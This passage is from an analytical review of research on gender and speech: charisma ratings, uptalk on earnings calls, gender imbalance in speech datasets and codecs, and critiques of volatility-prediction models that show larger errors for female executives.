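Novák-Tót and colleagues predicted that the women would outdo Jobs on all four cues. The prediction held for both women on only two: they hesitated less than he did and had higher relative energy. Only Winfrey used more emphatic accents, and only Rometty spoke faster. The women averaged 106 emphatic accents, fewer than Jobs's 119. The researchers still say that the results support their hypothesis on the whole.

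The energy result is hard to interpret. To allow for differences in recording volume, the researchers divided the level of each phrase by the speaker's average level on the word "so". The result therefore shows how loud a phrase was compared with that word, not how loudly the person spoke. Jobs would score lower than the women just by putting more stress on "so". Division also does not fully cancel the recording volume, because amplification adds a fixed number of decibels, which only subtraction would remove.

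The tests for rate and energy used more than 500 phrases from each speaker, which is enough to show that these three people spoke differently, but not that women and men in general do. Because Jobs was the only man in the sample, we can't tell his own habits from those of men in general. The researchers also left out pitch (F0), which Jobs may have used to make up for his hesitations. According to a review by Schuller, Amiriparian and colleagues (2023), in *Computational Charisma*, his pitch level approached that of female speakers, and his pitch range was almost twice Mark Zuckerberg's.

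More importantly, the study did not test whether listeners favour men. Novák-Tót and colleagues took this premise from earlier work on persuasion. In one of the studies they cite, men who argued without evidence in small groups convinced people more than women who did the same. The measurements fit either view, because three speakers could reach similar ratings with different mixtures of cues even if listeners had no bias. The study offers a hypothesis and a way to test it, and Novák-Tót and colleagues call for a study with more speakers and listeners.

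Later work has treated the 2017 study's premise as a finding. Niebuhr and colleagues cite the study for the claim that women sound less charismatic than men even when everything else, including prosody, is equal. A study that predicted share-price volatility from company earnings calls also draws on this research.

### A training course and its scoring system

Niebuhr and colleagues measured charisma with software called Pascal, which extracts prosodic measurements from a recording, compares them with the overdose thresholds, weights them by importance and combines them into one score. The developers set the thresholds and weights in listening experiments, taking the speaker's gender into account. They state that the score already corrects for listeners' bias, so a woman and a man with the same score give equally strong charisma signals.

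The study covered 72 people, 41 men and 31 women, in two courses for entrepreneurs. They each gave a three- to five-minute business presentation at the start of their course and again at the end, speaking in English, which was not their first language. In between, they uploaded recordings to Pascal and used its feedback to improve.

| Course | Men, start | Men, end | Women, start | Women, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
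| 12 weeks (20 men, 15 women) | 41.1 | 81.7 | 24.5 | 72.5 |
| 4 hours (21 men, 16 women) | 52.6 | 64.3 | 36.9 | 66.0 |
| Both | 46.9 | 72.8 | 30.7 | 69.1 |

The men's lead shrank from 16.2 points to 3.7. The women had caught up after the four-hour course but were still 9.2 points behind after the 12-week course. Men improved mainly by raising and varying their F0 and stressing more words. Women improved mainly through shorter phrases and better intensity and voice quality. No comparison group practised without the software, so some of the progress may have come from giving the same presentation again.

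No listeners rated these presentations, so the starting gap shows only that women scored lower on Pascal's scale. Its meaning depends on whether the scale scores women's and men's voices correctly, which Yang and colleagues doubt. They point out that the cues came from earlier research, mostly on male speakers, and may favour male speech. If women achieve charisma partly in other ways, the scale would miss it. Pascal is also the authors' patent-pending product, and the first author taught the courses, so independent tests of the scale would be valuable.

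### Larger groups of speakers

Yang and colleagues describe their study of charismatic speech as the first to be gender-balanced, with 30 women and 30 men, none of them celebrities. The women received a slightly higher average charisma rating, but the difference was not significant. Raters found the men more boring, less sincere and less fluent. This may be due to the material, since women gave 18 of the 27 talks to general audiences, and talks earned higher ratings than interviews.

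This result is weaker evidence about bias than it seems, because the researchers had used pilot ratings to choose a similar mix of charismatic, neutral and boring clips for each gender. That would remove most of any general difference between ratings of female and male speakers before the main study began. The comparison between male and female raters avoids this problem, because both groups rated the same pool of clips. Male raters found female speakers colder and more introverted than female raters did, but the paper reports no such difference for charisma. All the correlations between raters' characteristics and their ratings were weak, at most 0.20.

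*Vocal Fundamental Frequency and Sound Pressure Level in Charismatic Speech* (Signorello, Demolin and colleagues, 2019) used listener ratings only to select speakers, then measured how those speakers used their voices. The sample was 11 politicians from the United States, Italy, France and Brazil. Hillary Clinton and Carly Fiorina were the only women, so the study can compare women and men only among the five Americans.

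All five politicians spoke at a higher pitch to a crowd than in an interview. In interviews, the two women averaged 162 Hz and the three American men 129 Hz. At campaign events, the averages were 212 and 204 Hz. Barack Obama went from 112 Hz in an interview to 217 Hz at a rally, one hertz below Hillary Clinton. The difference in F0 between women and men can therefore nearly disappear in the kind of speech that charisma researchers tend to study. In semitones, the women had a wider pitch range than the American men, though Donald Trump's range at rallies was wider than Clinton's. Two women are too few to represent female politicians in general, and the study did not test whether listeners would rate a woman and a man differently for the same delivery.

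In a more recent study, *Speaker or Language?*, Hosseini-Kivanani, Taghva and colleagues (2026) measured 41 acoustic features that earlier research links to charisma in 400 spontaneous sentences from five female and five male politicians who speak both Luxembourgish and French in public. After their model had allowed for gender, language and sentence length, stable differences between individual speakers typically accounted for 56% of the remaining variation. The choice of language typically accounted for 0.5% of the total, and its effect did not reliably differ between women and men. No listeners took part, so the study did not test who sounded more charismatic. But if individuals of the same gender differ this much, comparing two women with one man provides very little evidence about gender.

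### The same speech from a woman and a man

A direct test would keep the words, melody and timing of a speech the same, change only the gender of the voice, and ask listeners to rate the speaker's charisma. An experiment in *Charisma and Gender in Pitching* (2023), a doctoral thesis from the University of Lausanne, comes close to this. Each of 558 online participants watched one of 16 videos in which a virtual woman or man pitched a new company. The wording and the body language were each either high or low in charisma. Participants took the role of investors and judged the company's market potential. The speaker's gender made no significant difference to their judgments.

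This is better evidence than any comparison of real speakers, who always differ in many ways. But charismatic wording and body language made no significant difference to the judgements either. The thesis suggests that information about the company, which was the same in every video, may have outweighed everything else. If charisma did not affect the judgements, a bias in how charismatic women seem would not have affected them either. Participants also saw the speaker, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the voice.

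Another part of the thesis examined a contest in which 296 British doctoral students each presented their research in three minutes. Charismatic techniques helped women and men equally, but women were less likely to reach the finals. These were real talks on different subjects, so the study can't establish that judges marked women down for the same performance.

The bias may depend on the speaker's position. In *Female leaders don't benefit from charisma like men do*, an Irish Examiner article, researchers describe experiments with over 3,000 people in the United States. Charismatic communication helped both women and men, and in some cases women gained more support than men. But women got the full benefit only if they already held formal authority, while men benefited whatever their title. The experiments tested the effect of charismatic techniques more than the sound of the voice, so they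 don't show whether pitch or resonance alone causes the difference.

On balance, the controlled experiments do not support the idea that listeners generally find women less charismatic than men who speak in the same way. It is plausible that they do when the women have no authority.

### Rising intonation on investor calls

Some of the largest datasets on reactions to women's voices come from earnings calls, in which executives discuss a company's results with financial analysts. In *Market Reactions to Gendered Speech Patterns*, Divakaruni, Fritsch and colleagues (2023) studied uptalk in calls by 2,993 US companies from 2010 to 2019. Uptalk is a rise in pitch at the end of a statement that makes it sound like a question. Linguists have found it more often in women and associate it with uncertainty.

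When female executives used more uptalk than the circumstances of the call predicted, analysts were less likely to recommend buying the shares and more likely to recommend selling them. Neither effect was statistically significant for male executives. But the estimated effect on buy recommendations was also negative for men, at about half the size, and the estimates are too uncertain to rule out an equal effect for both genders. The evidence for a gender difference is firmer in share trading. The gap between the prices at which traders offered to buy and sell, which widens when they see more risk, grew more with uptalk by women than with uptalk by men. It also grew by an extra 37% when a woman took over from a man answering questions, whether or not she used uptalk.

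The way the researchers measured uptalk is a serious weakness, because the measure contains no pitch. They cut each answer into 15-second chunks, measured the intensity of each chunk in decibels, and compared the last with the average of the earlier ones:

uptalk = (intensity of the last chunk / average intensity of the earlier chunks) − 1

If the last chunk was quieter, they set the value to zero. An answer that averages 60 decibels and ends with a chunk at 63 scores 0.05 whether the speaker's pitch rises or falls, and an answer at constant loudness scores zero even if every sentence ends on a rising pitch. Fifteen seconds of speech can also contain several sentences, while uptalk happens on the last syllables of one. The study therefore shows how markets respond when an executive's answer ends louder than its average, and its results may not apply to rising intonation.

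These reactions are not clear evidence of prejudice. After women used unexpected uptalk, their companies' earnings in the next quarter tended to be lower relative to trend and lower than analysts had forecast. Divakaruni and colleagues conclude that the analysts responded rationally to a real warning sign, and if anything reacted too little. They acknowledge that companies might leave questions about bad news to female executives, though they think this is unlikely for chief executives.

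Mohliver, Divakaruni and Fritsch (2023) are more critical of the analysts. In *Equity Analysts Downgrade Stock Recommendations When Female CEOs Use Uptalk*, they found that analysts and investors reacted badly to frequent uptalk from newly appointed female chief executives but did not react to it from newly appointed men. They see this as one reason why evaluations of women can diverge from their performance. Women and men did not say the same things in either study, so differences in content could have affected the results.

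### Listener ratings as training labels

Ratings of charisma could also be used as training data. Yang and colleagues mention that other researchers used online workers' ratings of an Irish politician's speeches to build a system that detects charisma. They also mention a study that rated 143 business executives, all men. Schuller and colleagues set out a plan for machines that recognise charisma in people and produce it themselves, for uses that include coaching.

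If listeners are biased, a model could learn the bias from their ratings. Suppose raters give a man 3.5 for a certain delivery and a woman 3.0 for the same delivery. A model trained to minimise the squared difference between its predictions and the ratings does best if it also predicts scores half a point lower for women for the same delivery. Chiu and colleagues found that speech models encode speakers' gender even when it is not given to them, so withholding it would not prevent this.

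The usual test, which compares a model's errors for women and men, would not reveal this bias. If listeners rated the man 3.5 and the woman 3.0, a model that predicts exactly those ratings makes no error for either, so its gender gap is zero. Adding more recordings of women would not help, because their ratings would have the same bias. To detect it, researchers would have to give the model the same speech in a female and a male voice and compare the scores.

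None of the studies above trained a model on charisma ratings and tested it in this way, so they do not show that the bias carries over from ratings to models. Pascal is the closest real case, because its developers used listener ratings to calibrate its scores. They also built in a correction for gender bias, but if listeners penalise women less than the developers assumed, or only in some situations, the correction would itself treat women and men unequally.

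## How can a shortage of female speakers in the training data make a model worse for women?

When the training data has few female speakers, a model that applies one rule to everyone will fit that rule mostly to men. A model that learns a separate rule for women may have too few examples to learn it well. A shortage doesn't always cause these problems, and performance gaps between men and women can also have other causes, such as telephone equipment that degrades women's speech more than men's.

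### How scarce women are

Garnerin, Rossato and Besacier (2019), in *Gender Representation in French Broadcast Corpora and Its Impact on ASR Performance*, counted the speakers in about 100 hours of French radio and television, from collections that most academic researchers in the field use. Women were 33.2% of the speakers but had 22.6% of the speaking time. Of the 95 "anchors", who spoke often and at length, 28 were women, and they averaged 15.9 minutes each, compared with 25.2 for the men. In a later French broadcast corpus of 307 hours, women had 27.3% of the speaking time, according to *Overlapped speech and gender detection with WavLM pre-trained features* (2022).

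Broadcasts are not typical of all speech data. Garnerin, Rossato and Besacier (2020), in *Gender Representation in Open Source Speech Resources*, surveyed 66 free corpora and counted 3,050 women and 3,022 men where they could establish gender. Most of these corpora were recorded for the purpose, so their makers could choose the speakers. In four corpora of speech that already existed, such as talks and interviews, only 67 of 210 speakers were women. A fifth such corpus, the audiobook collection LibriSpeech, was nearly balanced because its makers intended it to be. Corpora for speech synthesis had more women than men, 124 to 70. All these figures count speakers rather than speaking time, which only five of the 66 corpora reported by gender.

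Recent corpora with recruited speakers are often close to gender balance. Women are 52.8% of the 158,441 speakers in *VAANI* (2026), which was collected across India, and 133 of the 283 in *Sagalee* (2025), a corpus of the Oromo language. Women supplied 41.7% of the Spanish samples in *OK Aura, Be Fair With Me* (2026), a study of software that detects a voice assistant's wake-up phrase. In *Candor-LR* (2026), a set of conversations for speech recognisers that also use video, women make up an estimated 47% of the training data, based on software that guesses gender.

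Common Voice depends on volunteers, and far more men than women contribute in the three languages below. The counts come from Mozilla's *Common Voice Scripted Speech 25.0* (2026) and cover people who declared themselves female or male.

| Language | Clips by women | Clips by men | Women's share of these clips | Women's share of these speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 457,042 | 1,114,005 | 29% | 23% |
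| German | 83,135 | 588,070 | 12% | 16% |
| Spanish | 524,679 | 931,457 | 36% | 29% |

The true shares may differ, because 78% of the English speakers declared no gender, and they recorded 39% of the clips. *From Scarcity to Scale* (2026), a study of the Pashto part of Common Voice, notes that such figures reflect who is willing to give personal information as well as who takes part. In an earlier Pashto release, 98% of speakers gave no gender, so *Pashto Common Voice* (2026) concludes that nobody can assess that release's gender balance.

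Transgender and non-binary speakers are much scarcer than women in speech datasets. Only 28 of the nearly 100,000 English contributors chose either label. In *Queer inclusion in speech datasets*, Sheppard, Ovalle and colleagues (2026) audited six English datasets and found that these speakers made up at most 1.4% of any of them. The makers of one dataset left out non-binary speakers because they had so few recordings of them.

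### One rule for everyone

Suppose the right answer is 2 for every woman and 1 for every man, and a model is so simple that it has to give everyone the same answer, c. If women make up a share p of the training examples, the average squared error is

p × (2 − c)² + (1 − p) × (1 − c)²

This is smallest at c = 1 + p, the average of the right answers in the training data. The squared error is then (1 − p)² for women and p² for men.

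| Share of women (p) | Best single answer | Error for women | Error for men | Average error on this mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 1.12 | 0.77 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 0.29 | 1.29 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The first two shares match those in Common Voice's German and English clips. With 12% women, an answer of 1.5 would give both groups the same error but raise the average error from 0.11 to 0.25. Training that minimises average error therefore leads to an answer that is less accurate for women. Balancing the data lowers women's error by 0.52 and raises men's by 0.24.

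More data with the same mix of men and women would not help, because the best single answer would still be 1.12 with a million examples. The larger error for women also doesn't depend on their voices being harder to process, since men would have the larger error if they were 12% of the speakers.

Telling the model each speaker's gender would solve this example, because it could then answer 2 for women and 1 for men. But knowing the speaker's gender doesn't always help. Suppose the right answer is 2x for women and x for men, where x is a vocal cue with an average of 0 and a variance of 1 in both groups. A linear model with one weight for x and a separate input for gender can raise or lower all its answers for women, but it can't give the cue more weight for them. Its best weight is again 1 + p, and the errors are the same as in the table. Charisma ratings may follow this pattern, since Yang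 and colleagues found that intensity correlated with charisma only among women.

In large neural networks, the effect of one cue can depend on another, and Chiu and colleagues found that speech models encode the speaker's gender anyway. The one-rule problem is therefore more likely in small models that use a short list of measurements.

### Too few examples for a second rule

A model that can treat the groups differently still has to learn what is different about women, and for that it needs examples of women. Suppose it fits a separate linear rule to each group by least squares, choosing the weights that minimise the squared error. The rule has d features, such as F0 or jitter, and the group has n speakers. The answers also contain noise, meaning variation that the features cannot predict. Because the fit mistakes some of this noise for a real pattern, it makes errors beyond the noise itself.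 On average, this excess error is about

(d / n) × the variance of the noise

With 26 features, 43 women and 348 men, the excess is

women: 26 / 43 ≈ 0.60 times the noise variance

men: 26 / 348 ≈ 0.07 times the noise variance

Including the noise, which no model can predict, the total error is 1.60 times the noise variance for women and 1.07 times for men, so it is about 50% higher for women.

The approximation is too low for small groups. It is exact for new answers from people with the same measurements as the training speakers. For new people whose measurements follow a bell curve, the average excess is d / (n − d − 1) times the noise variance, which is about 1.6 times the noise variance for the women and 0.08 times for the men. The women's excess is so large because 43 speakers are barely enough to estimate 26 weights.

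In this case, the excess for women depends on how many women are in the data, not on their share of it. Having ten times as many speakers of each gender would cut the excess to about 0.06 for women and 0.007 for men, even though women would still make up 11% of the data. Removing 305 men would balance the data and close the gap, but only by raising the men's excess to about 0.60. Adding clips from the same 43 women would help less than adding new female speakers.

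Many real systems fall between these two cases. They share most of what they learn across all speakers and adjust it to different voices as far as the data allow. If the training data include few women, the adjustment for women's voices may be too small, so the system uses nearly the same rule for them as for men.

### When a shortage should do little harm

A shortage matters little if the same rule is right for both groups, because the model can learn it from everyone. With all 391 speakers and 26 features, the approximate excess is 0.07 for both women and men. This assumes that the rule holds across the whole range of voices. The F0s of women and men barely overlap, so the model may learn little from recordings of men about how a cue works at 200 Hz.

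Pretraining can also make up for a shortage. A self-supervised speech model pretrained on recordings of many women and men may need only a few new weights for its task. With 3 weights instead of 26, training on 43 women would give an excess of 0.07, about the same as training on 348 men gives with 26. But if the pretraining recordings were mostly of men, the shortage may only have moved to an earlier stage.

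A group can be a small share of a dataset and still have enough speakers for a model to learn from. The English part of Common Voice has 5,531 declared female speakers. With that many, a rule with 26 features would have an excess of about 0.005. Modern recognisers have millions of weights and do not follow this formula, but they should also gain less from each additional woman once they have learned from thousands.

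### Amplification

Amplification means that a model exaggerates a pattern in its training data. Suppose 70% of the people who call themselves students in a training text use the masculine form. A translation system that can't tell the speaker's gender gets the most answers right by always choosing the masculine, which turns 70% into 100%. The systems that Conti and colleagues studied behaved somewhat like this when they had no audio.

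Models that predict numbers often understate a difference instead. The single answer of 1.12 removes the real difference between women and men, although it is far less accurate for women. Ordinary least squares with an input for gender exactly reproduces each group's average answer in the training data, because the errors within each group add up to zero. To show amplification, researchers therefore have to compare the predicted difference between women and men with the true difference, rather than rely on a larger error for women.

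### Why the French gap came and went

Garnerin and colleagues trained a speech recogniser on their 100 hours of French broadcasts and tested it on another 70 hours. The average word error rate (WER) was 42.9% for women and 34.3% for men, a gap of 8.6 percentage points. The medians, which are less affected by a few very bad transcripts, show how much the gap depended on the kind of speech. Occasional speakers are those who spoke rarely and briefly on a show.

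| Speech tested | Median WER, women | Median WER, men |
|---|---|---|
| All | 29% | 25% |
| Anchors | 21% | 21% |
| Occasional speakers | 39% | 29% |
| Prepared speech, mostly news | 18% | 21% |
| Spontaneous speech, such as debates | 61% | 37% |

All these results came from the same recogniser, with the same shortage of women in its training data, so the shortage alone can't explain why there was a 24-point gap against women in spontaneous speech but none in prepared speech.

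Garnerin and colleagues suggest that the shortage matters when the recogniser has little speech from a speaker to adapt to. Their system adapted to each speaker's voice during the test. Anchors provide plenty of speech for this, but occasional guests provide little, so for guests the system stays close to its initial model, which was trained mostly on men's speech. The researchers propose repeating the test without adaptation. If they are right, a gap between women and men should then appear among anchors too.

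The type of speech may also matter. The recogniser was trained only on prepared speech, which differs from the speech in debates and entertainment shows. Lin and colleagues call unfairness that arises from this kind of mismatch "emergent bias". The mismatch could hurt women more if their speech already differed more from the training data, as Garnerin and colleagues argue, or if the women and men on these shows spoke differently. In a few shows, the recogniser did better on women.

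Differences in speaking style could also favour women. Adda-Decker and Lamel reported in 2005 that recognisers made fewer errors on women's speech than on men's in English and French broadcasts and phone calls. According to Garnerin and colleagues, Adda-Decker and Lamel suggested that more of the men were untrained speakers, or that the women's pronunciation was closer to the standard.

### Telephone codecs

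A codec compresses sound for transmission and rebuilds it at the other end. In *On the Language and Gender Biases*, Altwlkany, Kuric and Lacic (2025) passed English recordings of 630 American speakers through several codecs. They compared each result with the original using ViSQOL, software that estimates how good a recording sounds to listeners. By this measure, every codec preserved men's speech better than women's.

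The difference was largest for traditional telephone codecs. Women's average score was 1.24 standard deviations below men's with one version of G.711 and 1.18 below with the other. With both versions, at least three quarters of the women's recordings scored below three quarters of the men's. Infobip, the company whose employees wrote the paper, counted 4.3 billion telephone calls in the second half of 2024, and over 99% of them used G.711.

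The difference for Opus, a codec for internet calls, was 0.87 standard deviations at 8 kilobits per second but only 0.23 at 24. For EnCodec, a neural network that learned to compress sound from examples, it was 0.08 at 3 kilobits per second and 0.37 at 24. Altwlkany and colleagues suspect that the fixed rules of telephone codecs suit the spectrum of men's speech better and that EnCodec learned from reasonably balanced data, but they did not test either idea.

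Another possible cause is the limited frequency range of phone lines. G.711 samples sound 8,000 times a second, so it can preserve only frequencies below 4,000 Hz. In Cartei and colleagues' recordings, the average fourth formant was below this limit for men and just above it for women, so a phone call would preserve that formant for nearly all the men but lose it for most of the women. Opus can carry higher frequencies at higher bit rates, which would fit its shrinking gap.

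ViSQOL might be less accurate for women's voices, so tests with human listeners are important. In *Human-Centered Design of Voice Communications*, Holub and Kowalczuk (2023) analysed listening tests from 2019 to 2023 and found statistically significant differences in quality between transmitted female and male voices. These differences occurred even in some systems that carry a wide range of frequencies, so a narrow range is unlikely to be the only cause.

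Altwlkany and colleagues measured sound quality, not recognition errors, so the effect on recognisers is uncertain. If a codec has removed detail that a recogniser needs, recording more women over the same phone lines would not restore it, though training on those recordings might help the recogniser make better use of the detail that remains.

### Software settings and recording conditions

Software that measures voices can also work less well for women if its settings suit men. Programs that measure F0 search only between a lower and upper limit. With an upper limit of 250 Hz, all the men's voices in Pisanski and colleagues' study would be well within range, but the program would give the wrong F0 for the highest women's voices, often half the true value.

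Measuring formants can cause a similar problem. In a uniform tube, the fifth formant lies at 4.5 times the spacing between formants. With the average spacings that Cartei and colleagues measured, that is about 4,600 Hz for men and 5,300 Hz for women. A program set to find five formants below 5,000 Hz would suit the average man, but for the average woman it might split one formant in two or report a false one. A model that relies on such measurements could do worse on women even if its training data had equal numbers of men and women. Models that start from a spectrogram avoid this problem because they don't need separate pitch or formant measurements.

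Recording conditions can also create a gap. If most women in a test set call in by phone while the men sit in a studio, a recogniser will probably make more errors on the women, however many women it was trained on. Audiobooks vary less because everyone reads a prepared text. *Investigating the Impact of Gender Representation in ASR Training Data* (Garnerin, Rossato and Besacier, 2021) used LibriSpeech, a corpus of audiobooks, and found that changing women's share of the training data had little effect on overall accuracy, and that the choice of individual speakers mattered about as much as gender.

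## What did the study of company earnings calls find?

In *An Empirical Investigation of Bias in the Multimodal Analysis*, Sawhney, Aggarwal and Shah (2021) tested a model that predicts how much a company's share price will move after an executive speaks to investors. The model made larger errors when the executive was a woman. The researchers attribute this to acoustic differences between women's and men's voices and to the shortage of female executives. But a version that used only the transcript had nearly as large a gap between women and men, and only about 16 of the test calls were by women, so the study is weak evidence that women's voices caused the errors.

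### Predicting volatility from a call

On an earnings call, executives first read prepared remarks about the last quarter and then answer analysts' questions. The model predicts volatility, which measures how much the share price moves from day to day after the call:

v = ln √( Σ (rᵢ − r̄)² / n )

Here rᵢ is the proportional change in the share price on day i, r̄ is the average change and n is the number of days, which was 3, 7, 15 or 30. If a share gains 2% on the first day, loses 2% on the second and does not move on the third, its volatility is ln(0.0163), or about −4.1. Doubling all the movements adds 0.69 to the volatility, so an error of 0.69 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of two.

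*What You Say and How You Say It Matters* (Qin and Yang, 2019) bases its model on the theory that a speaker's voice can reveal doubts that the words conceal. The paper gives the example of a May 2017 call by Lisa Su, the head of the chip maker AMD. Her F0 rose 20% above her average of 203 Hz as she said that products were doing as well as expected, and the share price fell 16% after the call.

Qin and Yang downloaded 2,243 earnings calls from 2017 by companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. They matched each sentence of the transcript to its audio and kept only the speech of the executive who spoke most, usually the chief executive. They discarded about three quarters of the calls because the matching was unreliable.

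Sawhney and colleagues used 559 of the remaining calls, from 277 companies. They took the speakers' genders from pronouns in Reuters profiles, self-declared entries in the business database Crunchbase, and Wikidata. Women were 11.8% of the speakers.

The program Praat measured 26 acoustic features of each sentence: ten of pitch and voicing, four of intensity, eleven of jitter and shimmer, and the ratio of harmonics to noise. FinBERT, a language model trained on financial text, converted the words into a list of numbers. One neural network processed the sequence of acoustic measurements, another the sequence of words, and a third combined their outputs into a forecast. The researchers also trained an audio-only version and a text-only version.

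The researchers trained on 391 calls from January to early August, about 43 of them by women, and tuned the settings on another 56. They tested on 112 calls from late October to December, about 16 of them by women.

### Larger errors for women, with or without the voice

The table gives the mean squared error on the test calls, averaged over five training runs.

| Days after call | Audio: women / men | Text: women / men | Audio and text: women / men |
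|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.059 / 0.684 | 0.943 / 0.615 | 0.898 / 0.603 |
| 7 | 0.536 / 0.372 | 0.495 / 0.372 | 0.457 / 0.345 |
| 15 | 0.511 / 0.255 | 0.419 / 0.224 | 0.552 / 0.272 |
| 30 | 0.362 / 0.182 | 0.362 / 0.202 | 0.308 / 0.165 |

Every version was less accurate for women than for men over every period. Over three days, the audio model's typical forecast was off by a factor of about 2.8 for women and 2.3 for men.

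The text model received no acoustic information, but its three-day gap between men and women was nearly as large as the audio model's, at 0.33 compared with 0.38. In relative terms, the gaps were 53% and 55%. At 30 days, the two models had the same error for women, and the audio model's gap was larger only because its error for men was lower. Sawhney and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the audio carries the most bias.

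Adding audio to the text model made the gap slightly smaller at 3, 7 and 30 days. At 15 days, the combined model had the largest gap of the three models, 0.28, but the audio made forecasts worse for both men and women. If women's voices were the main problem, adding audio should have widened the gap more consistently.

A shortage of women in the data could still be the cause, because calls by women were as scarce among the transcripts as among the recordings. If women used different words or ran different kinds of companies, the text model would have had few examples of these to learn from.

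The test set is also too small to establish that there is a gap. If the audio model were equally accurate for both groups and its errors followed a bell curve, a test with 16 calls by women and 96 by men would still produce a gap at least as large as the one the study found for the three-day period about one time in five. Forecasts wrong by a factor of seven on two of the women's calls would be enough to produce it. The results for the other periods add little evidence, because they come from the same calls. The paper's standard deviations describe variation between training runs, not between calls.

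Sawhney and colleagues also write that such models "accentuate gender-based stereotypes". Squared errors can't show this, because they are the same whether a forecast is too high or too low, so the model may have overestimated the risk of companies run by women, underestimated it, or done both equally often. A larger error for women also doesn't show that the model amplified a stereotype. The paper cites the charisma study of Winfrey, Rometty and Jobs to support its claim, but that study did not test whether listeners favour men.

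### Changing the ratio of men to women

Sawhney and colleagues got their best evidence about training composition by training the model on different mixtures of calls, from equal numbers of men and women to eight men for every woman. As the share of women fell, the three-day error rose for women and fell for men. The error for women rose most in the audio model and least in the text model. The gap between men and women was much smaller with equal numbers, though the paper does not give its size.

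The result is hard to interpret because the paper doesn't state whether the total amount of training data stayed the same. The researchers may have kept all 43 women and added men, going from 86 calls to 387. The model's error for women would then rise because it fitted men more closely. Or they may have kept the total at 86 calls and cut the number of women from 43 to about 10. The error for women could then rise because the model had fewer women to learn from.

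In the first design, giving more weight in training to the women already in the data might be enough to fix the problem, but in the second, researchers would need to find more women.

The results are also harder to interpret because some companies appear in both the training and test data. In *Same Company, Same Signal*, Yu, Liu and He (2025) counted 178 earlier calls by the 112 test companies in this dataset. A training set with a larger share of women probably also has a larger share of earlier calls by the test companies whose speakers are women. The model could therefore improve by learning about those companies, without learning anything general about women's voices.

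Sawhney and colleagues suggest two remedies but leave both for future work. One is data augmentation, which creates altered copies of existing recordings. The other is adaptation across domains, in which a model first learns from other kinds of speech. Altered copies would add variety to the voices but would still come from the same 43 calls, with the same share-price movements, so they would probably do little if the problem lies in the companies.

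### The missing pitch difference

The researchers also compared the 26 acoustic measurements between women and men. Because 26 tests are likely to produce some false positives, they applied a Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence from each test. Thirteen differences remained significant. Men had higher values on 11 measures of jitter or shimmer, and women had higher numbers of vocal-fold pulses and cycles. Mean F0 and mean intensity did not differ significantly.

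The F0 result is hard to believe. In ordinary recordings, women's average F0 is roughly 80 Hz higher than men's, yet here the men's average was, if anything, higher. With about 66 calls by women and 493 by men, even a difference of 15 Hz should have been easy to detect.

The paper doesn't explain this, so the possible reasons are inferences. One is that some clips may contain the wrong speaker. When Qin and Yang checked their automatic matching, it was right in only 123 of 200 cases. They then kept only calls on which two matching methods roughly agreed, but errors could remain. A man's voice in a woman's clips would lower her average.

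Poor sound quality is another possible explanation. In *Earnings25*, a collection of more recent calls, recording quality varies because of telephone compression and background noise (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). Noise can make software report half or double the true F0. But telephone sound alone is unlikely to remove the whole difference, since Glover and Duhamel still found that women's F0 was 38 Hz higher than men's by phone.

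A mistake in calculating or averaging F0 would also be consistent with these results. Women's clips contained more vocal-fold pulses, as expected from higher voices, though longer clips would also contain more. Su's average of 203 Hz is normal for a woman, so the software could measure at least one female executive's F0 correctly.

If the F0 values are unreliable, the jitter and shimmer values are doubtful too, because the software has to find each vocal-fold cycle before it can measure irregularities. Noise also raises both measures, so the higher values in men may come from their recordings instead of their voices. The eleven results are all variants of these two measures, so they are not independent findings.

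Sawhney and colleagues suggest that the model may rely on jitter and shimmer as gender cues, but they did not remove these measurements to see whether the gap shrank. Qin and Yang removed five other measurements from the original model one at a time, and the overall error never rose by more than 0.7%. Repeating this test with separate results for women and men would show whether any single measurement contributes to the gap.

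### Were the women's companies harder to predict?

A gap could appear even if the model ignored its input. Suppose it gives every company the same forecast. Its mean squared error for a group is then

variance of the group's volatility + (group's average volatility − forecast)²

If volatility had the same average in both groups but a variance of 1.06 among the women's companies and 0.68 among the men's, this forecast would produce the whole three-day gap.

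The audio model may not have been much better than predicting the same volatility for every company. Yu and colleagues made that prediction for the test companies, using the average volatility that followed past calls, and got an error of 0.743 at three days and 0.389 at seven. The audio model's overall errors were 0.738 and 0.395. The two studies split the 559 calls into sets of the same sizes, so they probably used the same test calls.

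Yu and colleagues also predicted each company's volatility by averaging the volatility that followed its calls over the previous five years. This gave a three-day error of 0.569, lower than that of any of Sawhney and colleagues' models. On a newer dataset, models that used transcripts mostly reproduced each company's past volatility. Replacing the transcripts with a random code for each company worked about as well. A model that receives audio might similarly recognise a company by its chief executive's voice.

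The most useful check would be to score the constant forecast separately on the 16 calls by women and the 96 by men. If its gap is also about 0.38, differences in voice aren't needed to explain the audio model's gap. Researchers could then compare women's and men's companies in the same industry with similar past volatility. Sawhney and colleagues report neither comparison.

The volatility figures contain errors. Yu and colleagues found that in about two thirds of cases, companies released their results before the stock market opened, but the dataset starts counting on the following day, so it misses the day when the price usually moves most. For a November 2017 call by the retailer Target, the dataset gives a three-day volatility of −3.7, but the correct figure is −2.7, a difference larger than the audio model's typical error. If the women's companies tended to release their results at different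 times from the men's, these mistakes could create or hide a gap.

### Later earnings-call models

Two later papers measured gender gaps in similar models. *DocFin* (Mathur, Goyal and colleagues, including Sawhney, 2022) added tables from companies' official financial reports. *AMA-LSTM* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) used adversarial training, which trains a model to predict correctly even when its inputs are altered slightly in the way that most increases its error. The table gives the three-day gaps in mean squared error. In every case, the error is lower for men.

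| Study | Calls | Audio | Text | Audio and text | Financial tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sawhney and colleagues | 2017 dataset | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 | not tested |
| Mathur and colleagues | Larger dataset, 7% women | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Wang and colleagues | 2017 dataset | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.19 | not tested |
| Wang and colleagues | Larger dataset | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.23 | not tested |

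The model that used financial tables received neither the executives' voices nor their words, yet its gap was more than half as large as the audio model's. Differences between the companies therefore probably explain some of the gap in this dataset.

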